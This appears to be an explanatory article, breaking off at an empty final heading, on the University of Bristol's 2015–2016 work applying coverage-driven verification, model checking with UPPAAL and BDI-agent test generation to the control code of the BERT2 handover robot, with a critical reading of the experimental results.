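# Coverage-driven verification of human-robot interaction code at Bristol

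## The handover task and how a testbench judges the robot's code

Coverage-driven verification is a testing method that uses measurements of what the tests have exercised so far to choose which tests to generate next. Chip makers had used it for more than a decade when, in 2015, four researchers in Bristol applied it to the control code of a robot that hands objects to people. Dejanira Araiza-Illan, David Western and Kerstin Eder worked in the University of Bristol's Department of Computer Science, and Tony Pipe at the University of the West of England. All four also belonged to the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, which the two universities share. In *Coverage-Driven Verification* (2015), they built an automatic test environment and tried it on one task. They later extended it in *Model-Based, Coverage-Driven Verification and Validation* (2015), adding requirements on the robot's speed and another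 measure of coverage.

The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder, paid for the work through a £1.2 million project called "Trustworthy Robotic Assistants". According to Robotics Tomorrow's *BRL Collaborates in Project to Develop Trustworthy Robotic Assistants* (2013), Eder was principal investigator in Bristol, a Liverpool team under Michael Fisher and Clare Dixon supplied expertise in logic and formal analysis, and Kerstin Dautenhahn led a group at Hertfordshire. The project ran from April 2013 to October 2016, according to the university's catalogue entry for *Coverage-Driven Verification* (2015). In a later set of slides, *Gaining Confidence in the Correctness of Robotic and Autonomous Systems*, Eder presents the handover tests under the name of the Trustworthy Systems Laboratory, a Bristol group that researches systems whose trustworthiness can be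 demonstrated. The two papers name only the department and the robotics laboratory.

### Between a model and a real robot

Makers of industrial robots have mostly kept people safe by fencing the robots off or limiting their speed and force. A robot that hands parts to a person cannot work behind a fence, and tight limits rule out some of the jobs people want it to do. Safety then depends more on the software, so someone has to show that the software does what it should.

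One way is model checking, which exhaustively searches a simplified model to decide whether a stated property holds in it. The model has to be small, so engineers leave out most of the physics, including how the arm moves, what the sensors pick up and exactly where the person's hand is. Trials with the physical robot include all of this, but they need volunteers, safety assessments and expensive equipment, so a team can run only a few. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a trade-off between realism and how much of the system a technique can explore, and places simulation in the middle. A simulator can run the robot's real code against simulated physics many times, but it still only samples the possibilities, so its results depend heavily on which samples the engineers choose.

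At the time, many robotics teams either wrote a small set of tests by hand or generated a large number at random. Hand-written tests tend to miss situations their author did not foresee, and random testing may take an impractical number of tests to produce a rare but dangerous situation.

Chip designers had faced much the same choice. A chip has many functional blocks that are all active at once, and a robot's control software has modules for sensing, path planning, movement and top-level decisions that run side by side and exchange messages. In both, the possible orderings and combinations of events far outnumber the tests a person could write. Eder (2015), in *Practical Techniques for Verification and Validation of Robots*, explained the chip industry's solution with slides from Cadence, a maker of chip-design software. In the older method, directed testing, an engineer writes one test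 for each item in the plan and builds the check for a correct response into that test. The checks end up scattered through the test suite, and a change to the design can mean redoing many of them. In coverage-driven verification, a program generates random tests within constraints, separate monitors check every run, and coverage measurements show which goals the tests have not reached. Directed tests give results sooner because a coverage-driven team first has to build the automatic environment, so the coverage-driven method is worthwhile mainly for systems with many possible states and rare events that matter.

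### From voice signal to release

The Bristol team used BERT2, a humanoid torso, and studied a single handover, one step in a longer job in which the robot and a person assemble a table. The person starts the handover with a voice signal. BERT2 picks up the object, holds it out and signals that the handover has begun. The person signals back that they are ready, takes hold of the object and looks at it. BERT2 must then decide whether to let go.

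BERT2 decides whether to release the object based on three yes-or-no readings. The pressure reading shows whether the person is also holding the object, the location reading shows whether the person's hand is near it, and the gaze reading shows whether the person's head points towards it. BERT2 opens its gripper only if all three are good.

The code under test is the Python state machine that runs this sequence. It has about 210 statements (209 in the first version, 212 in the second) and runs unchanged inside the simulator. Its states follow the task: reset the arm, wait for the start signal, fetch the object and hold it out, announce the handover, wait for the person's signal, read the sensors, decide, release, and finish. Each waiting state has a time limit. If a signal or the sensor readings do not arrive in time, the program goes straight to the final state without releasing the object.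 BERT2 is then still holding the object, unless the missing signal was the start signal, in which case it has not yet picked anything up. The team assumed the sensors were perfect, so their tests check how BERT2 responds to readings but not whether the readings are correct.

### What the code must do

Araiza-Illan and colleagues began with five requirements and added three more in the follow-up:

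1. If the gaze, pressure and location readings are all correct, the robot releases the object.
2. If any of those readings is incorrect, it does not.
3. It decides within a time limit.
4. Every handover ends in a release, a refusal or a timeout.
5. The gripper does not close while the person is too close.
6. The robot starts at restricted speed.
7. It does not collide with itself at high speed.
8. It stays within limits that prevent dangerous accidental collisions.

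Requirement 1 is needed alongside requirement 2 because it rules out a robot that never lets go of anything, which would satisfy requirement 2 but be useless. The pairing goes back to *Towards safe human-robot interaction* (Grigore, Eder and colleagues, 2011), which studied a robot that serves drinks and looked for the moment when letting go is both safe and useful.

The team drew on ISO 13482, the 2014 international standard for robots that assist people, for the safety requirements. Requirement 8 was too vague to check, so they turned it into four rules about the speed of the robot's hand, with a threshold of 250 millimetres per second taken from ISO 10218-1, the standard for industrial robots. The first rule requires the hand to stay below that speed at all times. The other three apply the same limit whenever the robot is within 10 centimetres of the person, whenever it collides with anything,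 and whenever it collides with the person. A robot that follows the first rule therefore follows the other three. When a robot breaks the first rule, the other three distinguish a fast movement in empty space from a fast blow to somebody's hand.

### The four parts of the testbench

A testbench is the automatic environment around the code under test. The team built theirs on ROS (Robot Operating System), a widely used open-source platform for robot software, and Gazebo, a physics simulator that works with ROS. The testbench has four parts.

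The test generator starts from an abstract test, a sequence of high-level human actions such as "activate the robot", "wait", "signal readiness" and "look at the object", and fills in numbers to make a concrete test. For example, a waiting time of 40 units, at 0.05 seconds each, becomes two seconds. "Gaze correct" becomes a particular offset, distance and angle of the head, drawn from ranges that count as looking at the object.

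The driver runs the test by moving the simulated person, sending the person's signals to the robot and supplying the sensor readings. It also reacts to the robot, for example by waiting for BERT2 to announce the handover when a test requires it. The simulated person is only a floating head and a hand, which is enough to produce the three readings but not to simulate an elbow blocking the robot's arm.

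The checker assesses each run using monitors, small programs that each check one requirement. Whoever writes a directed test knows what should happen in it, but nobody has worked out the correct outcome of a randomly generated test, so the monitors have to detect a breach in any run.

The coverage collector records what each test exercised. Because everything runs in ROS, both the checker and the collector can read variables inside the robot's code as well as positions in the simulated world.

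### Two monitors at work

The monitor for requirement 1 stays idle until the sensor signal shows that gaze, pressure and location are all correct. It then waits for the signal that the robot has released the object. If that signal comes within 3 seconds, the monitor records a pass and goes back to idle. The requirement contains no deadline, but the team had to add one because a simulation ends and a monitor cannot wait forever for a release that should happen "eventually".

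They derived the monitor by hand from a formula in temporal logic, the notation that model checkers use for statements about time:

E<> (gaze correct ∧ pressure correct ∧ location correct ∧ object released)

The symbol E<> means "in at least one possible run, at some point", and ∧ means "and". The formula is weaker than the requirement, because it would be true of a robot that released the object once and refused every other time. The monitor is stricter, since it checks the release every time the three readings are correct. A "true" from the model checker and a pass from the monitor are therefore different pieces of evidence, although both are labelled "requirement 1".

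A deadline can also cause a monitor to miss a fault. The monitor for requirement 2 starts when any reading is incorrect and records a pass if 2 seconds go by without a release. If the robot wrongly let go after 2.5 seconds, the monitor would already have recorded a pass.

Requirement 5 concerns distances in space, which the team's formal model leaves out, so they wrote its monitor directly. The monitor starts each time the code calls the function that closes the gripper. It then reads the position of the person's hand from Gazebo and compares it with that of the robot's hand. It records a fail if the two centres of mass are within 0.05 metres of each other, and a pass otherwise. This is a narrow reading of "too close", because an adult's hand is much longer than 5 centimetres, and fingers could lie between the closing grippers while the centres were far enough apart for a pass. The monitor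 also does not check the head, and it reads the hand's position only when the code gives the command, so it would not detect a hand that moved in a moment later.

A monitor can also end a run with neither a pass nor a fail. The team recorded the result as "not triggered" if the monitor never started because its triggering event did not happen, and as "inconclusive" if it started but was still waiting when the simulation stopped.

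### Three measures of coverage

Code coverage is the share of the program's statements that the tests have executed. It is the easiest kind of coverage to collect, using a standard Python module, and it reveals code that no test has reached. It cannot show that the code is correct, and Eder told her students that "100% code coverage does not mean very much". In the handover, one test that ends in a release and another that ends in a refusal would together run most of the decision code, but they might not include a person who holds the object and has a hand near it but is looking away.

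Requirement coverage, which the papers call assertion coverage, records which requirements' monitors the tests have triggered. It reaches 100% when the tests have triggered every monitor at least once, whether the result was a pass or a fail. It guards against counting a requirement as satisfied when no test has checked it. However, a single bad gaze reading is enough to trigger the monitor for requirement 2, so the tests can cover that requirement without trying bad pressure or bad location.

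Cross-product coverage closes that gap by recording which combinations of human behaviour and robot response the tests have produced. Chip testers use the same method. In one of Eder's examples, a chip has four instructions of interest, each of which can take any of 256 values, and the tests should produce all 1,024 pairs. The handover has 11 human events. The person may never activate the robot, or may activate it but never signal readiness. After signalling readiness, the person may wander off the task, or may stay and produce one of the eight possible combinations of three yes-or-no readings. The robot has three possible outcomes (release, refusal and timeout), which makes 33 combinations in total.

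| What the person does | Events | Outcomes open to correct code | Reachable | Should never occur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never activates the robot | 1 | timeout | 1 | 2 |
| Activates it, never signals readiness | 1 | timeout | 1 | 2 |
| Signals readiness, all three readings correct | 1 | release, timeout | 2 | 1 |
| Signals readiness, at least one reading incorrect | 7 | refusal, timeout | 14 | 7 |
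| Signals readiness, then leaves the task | 1 | refusal, timeout | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 11 | | 20 | 13 |

The tests should cover the 20 reachable combinations. A timeout with three correct readings is reachable and breaches no requirement, because the program can run out of time in its sensing state before it decides anything. The other 13 combinations should be unreachable if the code is correct. Ten of them are releases to a person who was not ready, so a test that produced one would reveal a bug. Seven of those ten are releases after an incorrect reading, which requirement 2 forbids.

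### What to do about a hole

A coverage hole is a statement, requirement or combination that no test has yet reached. Araiza-Illan and colleagues list ways to generate tests that fill these holes, roughly in order of effort: draw more random tests, add constraints that steer the random draws, derive tests from a formal model, and, as a last resort, write a directed test by hand. Coverage is then measured again with the new tests, and the process repeats.

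Running more tests will not close every coverage hole. If no test can reach a block of code, there may be a bug in the block or upstream of it, which the robot's designers need to investigate. The monitor or formal property may also express the requirement badly and wait for an event that correct code never produces. Or the testbench may be at fault, because its simulated person cannot perform the action needed to reach the hole. The team met a case of this kind in their first experiments, when a few random tests activated the robot so late that the simulation stopped before the monitor for requirement 4 could reach a verdict. They could have fixed this without changing the robot's code, by extending the simulation, making the monitor choose pass or fail at the end, or setting such tests aside as trivial and steering the generator away from them.

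Choosing between them takes judgement, so the loop is only partly automatic. Researchers had tried using machine learning to turn coverage measurements into new tests, but the Bristol team thought this was hard to do in practice and expected that engineers would still do much of the work.

### Robot testing a decade later

Open-source robotics projects still show little of this discipline. In *Beyond the Control Equations*, Chur, Johnsen and colleagues (2026) examined 141 GitHub repositories of ROS-based robot software, which contained 184 controllers, the modules that generate commands for a robot's motors. They found simulation in 78 repositories, a generous count, since they accepted a simulator's configuration or launch file as evidence. Only one of the 141 included predefined, repeatable scenarios, which were a circle, a figure of eight and a straight line. Most developers appear to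 have started the simulator and watched. Chur and colleagues found no explicit test oracles (rules that decide whether a run has passed), coverage criteria, coverage reports or monitors that check a program as it runs.

Their sample does not perfectly match BERT2, because most of the controllers steer wheels, drones or arms along a path, which is a lower layer of software than the code that decides whether to let go of an object. Tests on physical robots also leave no trace in a repository, so the 51 projects without any sign of testing may still have been tested this way. Developers who had written pass rules and coverage targets for simulated runs, however, would normally keep them in the repository with the code.

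## Generating tests by random sampling and by model checking

Because the monitors can assess any run, a program can choose the tests. Araiza-Illan and colleagues split this choice into two steps, first composing an abstract test and then drawing the numbers that make it concrete.

Their example has nine actions and leads to a correct release. Most of the durations below come from the follow-up experiments in *Systematic and Realistic Testing in Simulation of Control Code for Robots* (Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues, 2015), presented at the TAROS robotics conference in 2016.

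| Abstract test | Concrete test |
|---|---|
| Activate the robot | First voice command, lasting 5 seconds |
| Wait 40 units | Wait 2 seconds |
| Wait for the robot to announce the handover | Wait up to 60 seconds |
| Signal readiness | Second voice command, lasting 2 seconds |
| Wait 10 units | Wait half a second |
| Stay on the task | The person does not leave |
| Gaze correct | Head at an angle of 30, from a permitted range of 15 to 40, with an offset and distance drawn the same way |
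| Pressure correct | A value from the range that counts as holding the object |
| Location correct | A value from the range that counts as a hand near the object |

Choosing the order of the actions separately from the numbers splits one large search problem into two simpler ones. One abstract test can then produce many concrete tests.

The Bristol tests act on the simulated person and sensors, whereas a conventional software test would feed chosen values straight into the program. A voice command, for example, goes to a simulated voice sensor, and only the sensor's output reaches the robot's code, with whatever delay the simulation adds. The tests avoid direct input because, as Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder (2016) argued in *Model-Based Testing, Using Belief-Desire-Intentions Agents, of Control Code for Robots*, it can easily create situations that would never occur in practice.

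Some tests are still unrealistic. The abstract test sets gaze, pressure and location separately, so two of the eight combinations have correct pressure and incorrect location. In those tests, the person is holding an object but their hand is not near it. This is impossible if the person has one hand and the sensors are perfect, but a faulty location sensor on a real robot could produce the same readings.

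### Three ways to choose the actions

The unconstrained generator draws actions uniformly from everything the simulated person can do and strings them together. The draws are pseudorandom, so the team can repeat any test. The simulated person ignores the handover protocol and may, for instance, signal readiness before asking for anything.

The constrained generator fixes the opening actions of each test and chooses the rest at random. In the first experiment, every test it generated began with the first four actions in the table, from activating the robot to signalling readiness.

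The third method uses UPPAAL, a model checker for timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. The team built six automata by hand: one for the robot's code, one for the sequence of the person's actions, one each for gaze, pressure and location, and one for the sensors. An engineer writes a property describing a situation, such as "all three readings are correct and the robot has released the object". UPPAAL searches the combined automata and, if it finds a way to reach that situation, prints a trace of the steps that lead there.

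The team deletes the robot's steps from the trace, leaving the steps of the person and the sensors as an abstract test. In the simulator, the real code controls the robot, and it may not behave as the model did. In the follow-up, the team ran 20 concrete versions of the abstract test for a correct release, of which 17 ended in a release and 3 in a timeout.

### What "true" means in the model

The property for requirement 2 (do not release the object if any reading is incorrect) has the same weakness as the one for requirement 1, which a single correct release makes true:

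E<> ((gaze incorrect ∨ pressure incorrect ∨ location incorrect) ∧ object not released)

Here ∨ means "or". The formula asks whether the robot can ever have a bad reading and still be holding the object. A robot that wrongly let go nine times out of ten would satisfy it. Requirement 2 is a prohibition, so a proof would need a statement about every run, roughly:

A[] ¬(any reading incorrect ∧ object released)

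A[] means "in every run, at every moment", and ¬ means "not".

The weaker E<> form suits test generation because a model checker can print a run that satisfies it. If an A[] property holds, no single run demonstrates it, so there is no trace to turn into a test. The first paper used its formulas both to generate tests and to check the model, and reported requirements 1 to 4 as "true" in the model. For requirements 1 and 2, whose formulas it prints, this means only that the model contains a run satisfying the formula, so the evidence about the code itself comes from the monitors.

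Webster and colleagues later wrote the release requirement in a stronger form:

G (readings correct ⟹ F handover successful)

G means "at every moment", F means "eventually" and ⟹ means "implies". They warned that any such translation can misrepresent the requirement. In their own model, a handover is successful once the robot has let go, even if the person then drops the object.

### The release that random tests did not reach

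In the first experiment the team ran 100 unconstrained random tests, 100 constrained random tests and four model-based tests, one for each of requirements 1 to 4. No monitor reported a failure. None of the 200 random tests triggered the monitor for requirement 1, whereas three of the four model-based tests did. The monitor for requirement 2 completed its check in 33 unconstrained tests, 87 constrained tests and one model-based test.

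The monitor for requirement 3, the time limit on decisions, also recorded 33 and 87 passes in the two random sets. Every decision the robot made in a random test was therefore a refusal. The coverage collector likewise showed that no random test had executed the "release" block, which opens the gripper. The model-based test for requirement 1 executed it.

Two tests in each random set activated the robot so late that the monitor for requirement 4 reached no verdict. Late activation makes sense in the unconstrained tests but is hard to explain in the constrained ones, which were supposed to activate the robot immediately.

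The follow-up repeated the comparison with new tests and all eight requirements. Again, none of the 100 unconstrained or 100 constrained tests triggered the monitor for requirement 1. Two of the four model-based tests triggered it, and both passed.

For cross-product coverage, the team ran another 440 tests in three rounds:

- In the first round, 100 unconstrained tests reached 7 of the 20 reachable combinations.
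- The team then wrote a property for each missing combination and ran 160 model-based tests, made from eight abstract tests with 20 concrete versions each. These raised the total to 15.
- The five combinations still missing were all timeouts. The team shortened the maximum timeouts when filling in the numbers and ran 180 more tests, which completed the set.

None of the 440 runs produced any of the 13 combinations that correct code should never allow.

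Most random sequences in the first round never reached the readings. In 55 of the 100 tests the person never activated the robot, and in another 11 the person activated it but never signalled readiness. Of the 34 tests that reached the readings, 26 had all three incorrect and eight had exactly one correct. A missing reading counts as incorrect, so a random sequence produces a release only if it includes all three "correct" actions at the right stage. The constrained generator gets more tests to that stage but still leaves the readings to chance, so it produced many more refusals and no releases.

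The same problem appeared in a longer task, in which BERT2 hands over the four legs of a table. Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder (2016), in *Intelligent Agent-Based Stimulation for Testing Robotic Software in Human-Robot Interactions*, drew random sequences from ten possible commands, but the protocol requires a very specific order within time limits. Only one test in 100 led to a correct release. The odds are still better than the one in a million for drawing six particular commands in one exact order, because some commands can change places and a sequence can include extra ones.

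### Faults in speed, collision and grip

The first experiment found no breaches, but it did not monitor speed. The follow-up monitored speed and found several faults. For each monitor, the table shows how many of the tests that triggered it failed.

| Requirement | Unconstrained (100 tests) | Constrained (100 tests) | Model-based (4 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper does not close near the person's hand | 2 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 4 |
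| Robot starts at restricted speed | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 4 of 4 |
| No self-collision at high speed | 0 of 14 | 0 of 22 | 0 of 2 |
| Hand always below 250 mm/s | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 4 of 4 |
| Below 250 mm/s within 10 cm of the person | 98 of 98 | 100 of 100 | 4 of 4 |
| Below 250 mm/s in any collision | 91 of 96 | 99 of 99 | 4 of 4 |
| Below 250 mm/s in a collision with the person | not triggered | not triggered | 1 of 1 |

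The robot broke the speed limit in every run, both at the start of the handover and when it picked up the object. Detecting this fault required a speed monitor but not carefully chosen tests, because the program moves the arm to its starting position even if the person never speaks.

The collision with the person was partly luck. The team had aimed the four model-based tests at requirements 1 to 4, and the automata contain no arm or hand positions, so the team could not have written a property specifying a collision. The collision resulted from the numbers in the concrete test and the simulated physics. Tests that follow the protocol may bring the person's hand to the object more often, making contact more likely, but one collision in four tests is too little data to estimate how often collisions would happen.

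Only the unconstrained tests caught the gripper closing near the person's hand. This fault appears only if the person reaches in while the robot is still picking up the object, which the protocol does not call for. In a test where the person waits for the robot to announce the handover, the gripper has already closed by the time the hand arrives. That probably explains why the constrained tests missed the fault even though they triggered the monitor for it in every run. The unconstrained tests triggered it in fewer than half of their runs and found two failures.

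### How the team repaired the speed fault

Araiza-Illan and colleagues fixed the speed fault in their simulator for the table task by setting a speed limit in MoveIt!, the software package that plans the arm's movements. The robot then obeyed the limit in all 168 tests, which also showed that the high-level code did not interfere with the planner's settings.

The repaired robot, however, had to meet a different speed limit: 0.25 radians per second at each joint, instead of 250 millimetres per second at the hand. Meeting the new limit does not guarantee meeting the old one. A hand one metre from a joint turning at 0.25 radians per second already moves at 250 millimetres per second, and several joints turning together can move it faster.

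The repair did not resolve every problem with the single handover either. Webster and colleagues later found that the robot broke its starting-speed requirement in 63 of 500 simulations and 20 of 98 trials with the physical robot.

### What the models cost

Four model-based tests triggered every monitor in the follow-up, but someone first had to build the automata. Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder (2016) recorded the effort for the table task in *Model-based Test Generation for Robotic Software*, which compared automata with another kind of model. The automata took about ten and a half hours to build and ran to 725 lines, compared with 264 for the robot program they helped to test. The team also wrote 91 properties by hand. UPPAAL then took between 0.001 and 33 seconds to generate each test, so most of the effort was human work.

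A model with too many variables has too many states to search, so engineers simplify it by hand, often several times. Writing properties that reach enough of the model requires a good understanding of both formal logic and the task, and Araiza-Illan and colleagues call the process "often error prone".

The team also had to trust that the model matched the code. In one place in the first paper, they say they verified the match by bisimulation analysis, which checks whether each of two systems can match every step the other takes. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that establishing the model's correctness is beyond its scope, and they list further bisimulation work as a future task. For the later table model, the team stepped through the automata and checked their behaviour empirically, which does not prove equivalence.

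A mismatch between the model and the code would harm the model-checking results more than the tests. A property that is true of a wrong model may be false of the robot, but a test derived from that model still runs the real code, and the monitors still check what the code does. The tests are more likely to miss behaviour that the code has and the model lacks, because no property will lead to a test of it. Random tests and code coverage offer some protection against this.

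Neither handover paper compared the model-based tests with handwritten ones. An engineer who knew the protocol could probably have written the nine-action example in a few minutes. Constraining the random generator more tightly might also have produced a release, as the first paper acknowledges. Model checking is more useful when there are many combinations to reach, as in the cross-product experiment.

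### Model-based testing in 2026

Model-based testing is now well established in research on robot software. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026) surveys 247 papers on robot testing, including the Bristol follow-up. It counts 47 papers on black-box methods, which derive tests from a system's specified behaviour, and the largest group of these, with 21 papers, is on model-based testing. Only two papers used white-box methods, which derive tests from the code itself, and the survey found none that generated tests specifically to execute every statement. The Bristol team measured how many statements its tests executed but derived the tests from other sources.

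Random generation has developed too. The survey found eight papers on fuzzing, which runs a program on large numbers of random inputs and often uses code coverage to guide the next ones. One tool, PHYS-FUZZ, uses the robot's size, path and time to impact to steer its tests towards likely collisions.

Researchers still use UPPAAL to test robots. The TestIt framework connects it to tests of ROS packages. TestIt can also generate models from behaviour trees, a common way of laying out a robot's decisions, which removes some of the manual work. But Chur and colleagues describe developing a model as "a complex, challenging task", and found that robot testing is often ad hoc and relies on the developers' experience.

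## Generating tests with belief-desire-intention agents

Building automata by hand and writing a logical property for every test is slow, so in 2016 the Bristol team tried using belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents as models instead. A BDI agent is a program that chooses plans based on its goals and its beliefs about the world. Researchers had already used such agents to make decisions for robots. Araiza-Illan and colleagues used them to model the person working with the robot, and as far as they knew, nobody had generated tests from BDI agents before.

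### From a theory of intention to a program

The architecture goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman. In *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), Bratman argued that intentions are a separate state of mind, not just a combination of desires and beliefs, as some philosophers held. People settle on plans in advance, which helps them coordinate their own later actions and coordinate with other people. A person can reasonably want to play basketball today and also want to finish a paper today, knowing there is time for only one. Intending to do both would be irrational, because intentions have to fit together into a plan the person could carry out. In a later book, *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Bratman describes these plans as partial, so a person can fill in the details as they go.

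The Bristol team programmed their agents in Jason, a Java framework for the agent language AgentSpeak. A Jason agent has beliefs, goals and a library of plans. A belief is an entry in the program's memory, such as "leg" for "the person has asked for a leg". Each plan specifies an event that triggers it, the beliefs that must hold, and the actions to take. An action can also set a new goal, and Jason then looks up another plan for it, so the agent builds its sequence of actions as it runs.

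BDI agents suit a simulated co-worker because a handover follows a protocol. A random generator ignores the order of the steps, whereas a BDI agent takes each step when its conditions hold, and can abandon the task if it acquires the belief that it is bored. However, the agent is only as human-like as the plans an engineer has written for it. Araiza-Illan and colleagues based their claim of realism on the architecture and did not compare the agents' behaviour with real people's.

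### Four legs and imperfect sensors

The team tried the agents on the table-assembly task. The table counts as complete if the person receives all four legs within a time limit. The program's 264 statements form a state machine with 14 states and 22 transitions.

The team had assumed perfect sensors for the single handover, but this simulator added errors. A leg could wobble in the robot's hand and upset the pressure reading, something could block the view of the person's head or hand, and noise could disturb the voice commands. BERT2 may therefore refuse to give a leg to a person who does everything right. The person may also get bored and walk away. If BERT2 decides that the person is not ready, it discards the leg and sends it back to be supplied again.

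### How a belief becomes a test

The model contains an agent for the person, one for the sensors and one for the robot's code. A fourth agent controls the others by giving them beliefs. In the team's example, the controlling agent sends the human agent the belief "leg2". The human agent already has the goal "activate", and its library contains this plan:

`+!activate : leg2 <- .send(robot_code,tell,leg).`

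This means that if the agent has the goal "activate" and the belief "leg2", it sends the robot agent the belief "leg". Until then the robot agent has been repeating a plan that does nothing but wait. The new belief makes another plan applicable:

`+!waiting : leg <- !grabLeg.`

The robot agent now has the goal of fetching a leg, and the run continues through the rest of the handover. The team records the plans the agents carried out. As with the automata, it keeps only the steps of the person and the sensors as an abstract test.

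The agents do all their reasoning before the simulation starts. The simulated person then follows the recorded sequence, which includes pauses to wait for the robot's signals. If the real code does something the robot agent did not do, the simulated person cannot make a new plan.

### Choosing among 38 beliefs

The controlling agent can plant 38 beliefs. Four set the number of legs to request, two set whether the person gets bored, and 32 set the readings (eight combinations of gaze, pressure and location for each of four legs). A run could start with any subset of these beliefs, which gives 2³⁸ (about 275 billion) possibilities.

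Many of the subsets make no sense, such as those where the person is both bored and not bored. Choosing exactly one option from each group leaves 4 × 2 × 8⁴ = 32,768 combinations, which matches the total in the team's first paper on agents. Simulating them all, at up to 300 seconds each, could still take almost four months. Most of the simulations would also be wasted because they would not complete the handover protocol.

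The team first chose 130 subsets by hand, aiming to cover every number of legs, bored and patient people, and correct and incorrect readings. These became 138 concrete tests, only one of which produced correct readings for all four legs. For comparison, the team also drew 100 subsets at random from six groups of beliefs.

They then automated the choice with Q-learning, a method in which a program tries actions, receives rewards and learns which actions tend to pay off. Araiza-Illan and colleagues defined an action as adding one belief to the subset, and a state as the plan that the agents have just triggered. The program keeps a value Q(p, b) for adding belief b after plan p, and updates it after running the agents:

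Q(p, b) ← (1 − α) Q(p, b) + α [r + γ max Q(p′, b′)]

Here r is the reward, p′ is the next plan, and the maximum is taken over the beliefs b′ that could be added next. The discount factor γ, set at 0.1, gives later rewards little weight. The learning rate α controls how much each result changes the old value.

The reward depended on how many of the human agent's 48 plans and the robot agent's 12 plans the run covered. It was +100 for maximum coverage and −100 for poor coverage. Nearly maximum coverage earned +5 for the human agent and +1 for the robot agent. At first all beliefs were equally likely to be chosen. As their values changed, the probability of choosing a belief became proportional to e^(Q/10), where Q is the belief's value, so a belief whose value was 10 points higher than another's was about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen.

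The values had almost stopped changing after about 300 iterations, which took three hours. The team ran 700 more to confirm this, then used the best and second-best subsets to produce 134 tests.

This convergence is weak evidence that the program had found the best subsets. The learning rate was 0.1 × 0.9ʲ at iteration j, so by iteration 100 even a reward of 100 would move a value by less than 0.0003. The values would have settled whether or not the choices were good. In addition, the rewards measured coverage of the model, and the robot's real code was not used until the tests were run.

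### What the learned tests reached

All three ways of choosing beliefs produced tests that reached the highest possible code coverage. The table shows how often each monitor reported a failure, out of the tests that triggered it. The plain random tests used no agents.

| Requirement | Beliefs chosen by hand (138 tests) | Beliefs chosen at random (100) | Beliefs chosen by learning (134) | Plain random tests (100) |
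|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release the leg if all readings are correct | 1 of 91 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 24 | 0 of 1 |
| Do not release it if any reading is incorrect | 0 of 100 | 0 of 73 | 0 of 94 | 0 of 18 |
| Do not close the gripper near the person's hand | 12 of 138 | 10 of 99 | 11 of 132 | 20 of 36 |
| Keep to the joint speed limit | 0 of 138 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 134 | 0 of 100 |

Araiza-Illan and colleagues concluded that the learning version clearly outperforms existing approaches in coverage, diversity and automation. Of these three claims, the results best support the one about automation. Learning triggered the release monitor in 18% of its tests, compared with 7% for randomly chosen beliefs and 1% for plain random tests. Beliefs chosen by hand triggered it in 66%, and only these tests exposed the one failure, a release that came too late. The team objected that choosing beliefs by hand takes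 a lot of effort and produces tests with little variety, but did not report the hours it took. The learning version also needed some human guidance, since the team built the agents and made every subset of beliefs start with a request for one to four legs.

Plain random tests were much the best at catching the gripper closing near the person's hand, as they had been in the single handover.

### Agents against automata

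The third 2016 paper compared BDI agents with timed automata and plain random tests. Araiza-Illan and colleagues ran 160 tests per method on the table task and 50 per method on a new task. In the new task, a wheeled robot, TIAGo, helps a person with limited mobility at home. It brings food to the table, clears the table, and checks the fridge door and the sink taps. A small dog lives in the flat, and the robot should stop if its laser scanner detects anything within 20 centimetres. The control program has 265 lines.

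BDI tests reached 92% code coverage on the table task, the highest possible, and 86% in the home, the highest of the three methods, although random tests covered more code there at first. For cross-product coverage, tests from both kinds of model reached all 14 groups of combinations in the table task, while random tests reached 11. In the home, all three methods reached all six groups.

The agent models were quicker to build than the automata. The table model took about 6 hours, compared with 10.5 for the automata, and the home model took about 3 hours, compared with 5.5. The home model also needed fewer lines, 131 compared with 722. The times are approximate and are for a roboticist with similar training in both tools. The team did not report which model was built first, so some of the difference in time may come from already understanding the task when building the second.

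The next table covers the requirements that at least one method found the robot to violate. It again gives failures out of the tests that triggered the monitor.

| Task and requirement | Plain random | Automata | BDI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table: decide within the time limit | 4 of 23 | 50 of 87 | 16 of 61 |
| Table: release if all readings are correct | 0 of 3 | 10 of 45 | 5 of 36 |
| Table: do not release if any is incorrect | 0 of 24 | 0 of 97 | 2 of 65 |
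| Table: do not close the gripper near the hand | 31 of 64 | 2 of 130 | 4 of 83 |
| Home: bring food taken from the fridge to the table | 7 of 23 | 11 of 30 | 6 of 23 |
| Home: wait at the recharge station when idle | 7 of 26 | 16 of 29 | 7 of 28 |
| Home: stay below 0.25 metres per second | 11 of 49 | 19 of 48 | 8 of 48 |
| Home: do not stand still for long elsewhere | 36 of 49 | 46 of 48 | 38 of 48 |

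In the table task, BDI tests exposed four violated requirements, compared with three for automata tests and two for random tests. Araiza-Illan and colleagues called the BDI tests the most effective at finding violations, but the fourth requirement was violated in only two of the 160 BDI runs. If two failures were equally likely to occur in any of the 320 BDI and automata runs, both would occur in BDI runs about one time in four.

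The two failures may not be a new fault. The team attributed the violations of all three decision requirements to the robot sometimes failing to decide in time. If that is right, BERT2 did not hand a leg to someone who was not ready. The automata had already exposed slow decisions in 50 runs, three times as many as the BDI tests.

In the home, all three methods found all four violations, and automata produced the most failing runs for each. Many of those runs repeated the same situation, so the higher count does not show that automata are better at finding faults. The team made the 50 automata tests from 23 abstract tests, while each of the 50 BDI tests had its own. In the table task, 160 runs came from 91 abstract tests with automata and 131 with BDI. Most of the home failures happened because the robot hit the dog, fell over and could not get up, so it failed whatever it was supposed to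 do next. The speed violations occurred because nothing in the control of the robot's base enforced the limit.

The main case for BDI agents is therefore that they gave similar coverage with less modelling work. Araiza-Illan and colleagues acknowledged that both programs were small and that the method still needed trials on industrial-sized code and richer tasks. They also noted that generating tests before the run works only if the robot and its surroundings do not change, so a robot that learns would need tests generated during the run.

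### Pedestrians and trains

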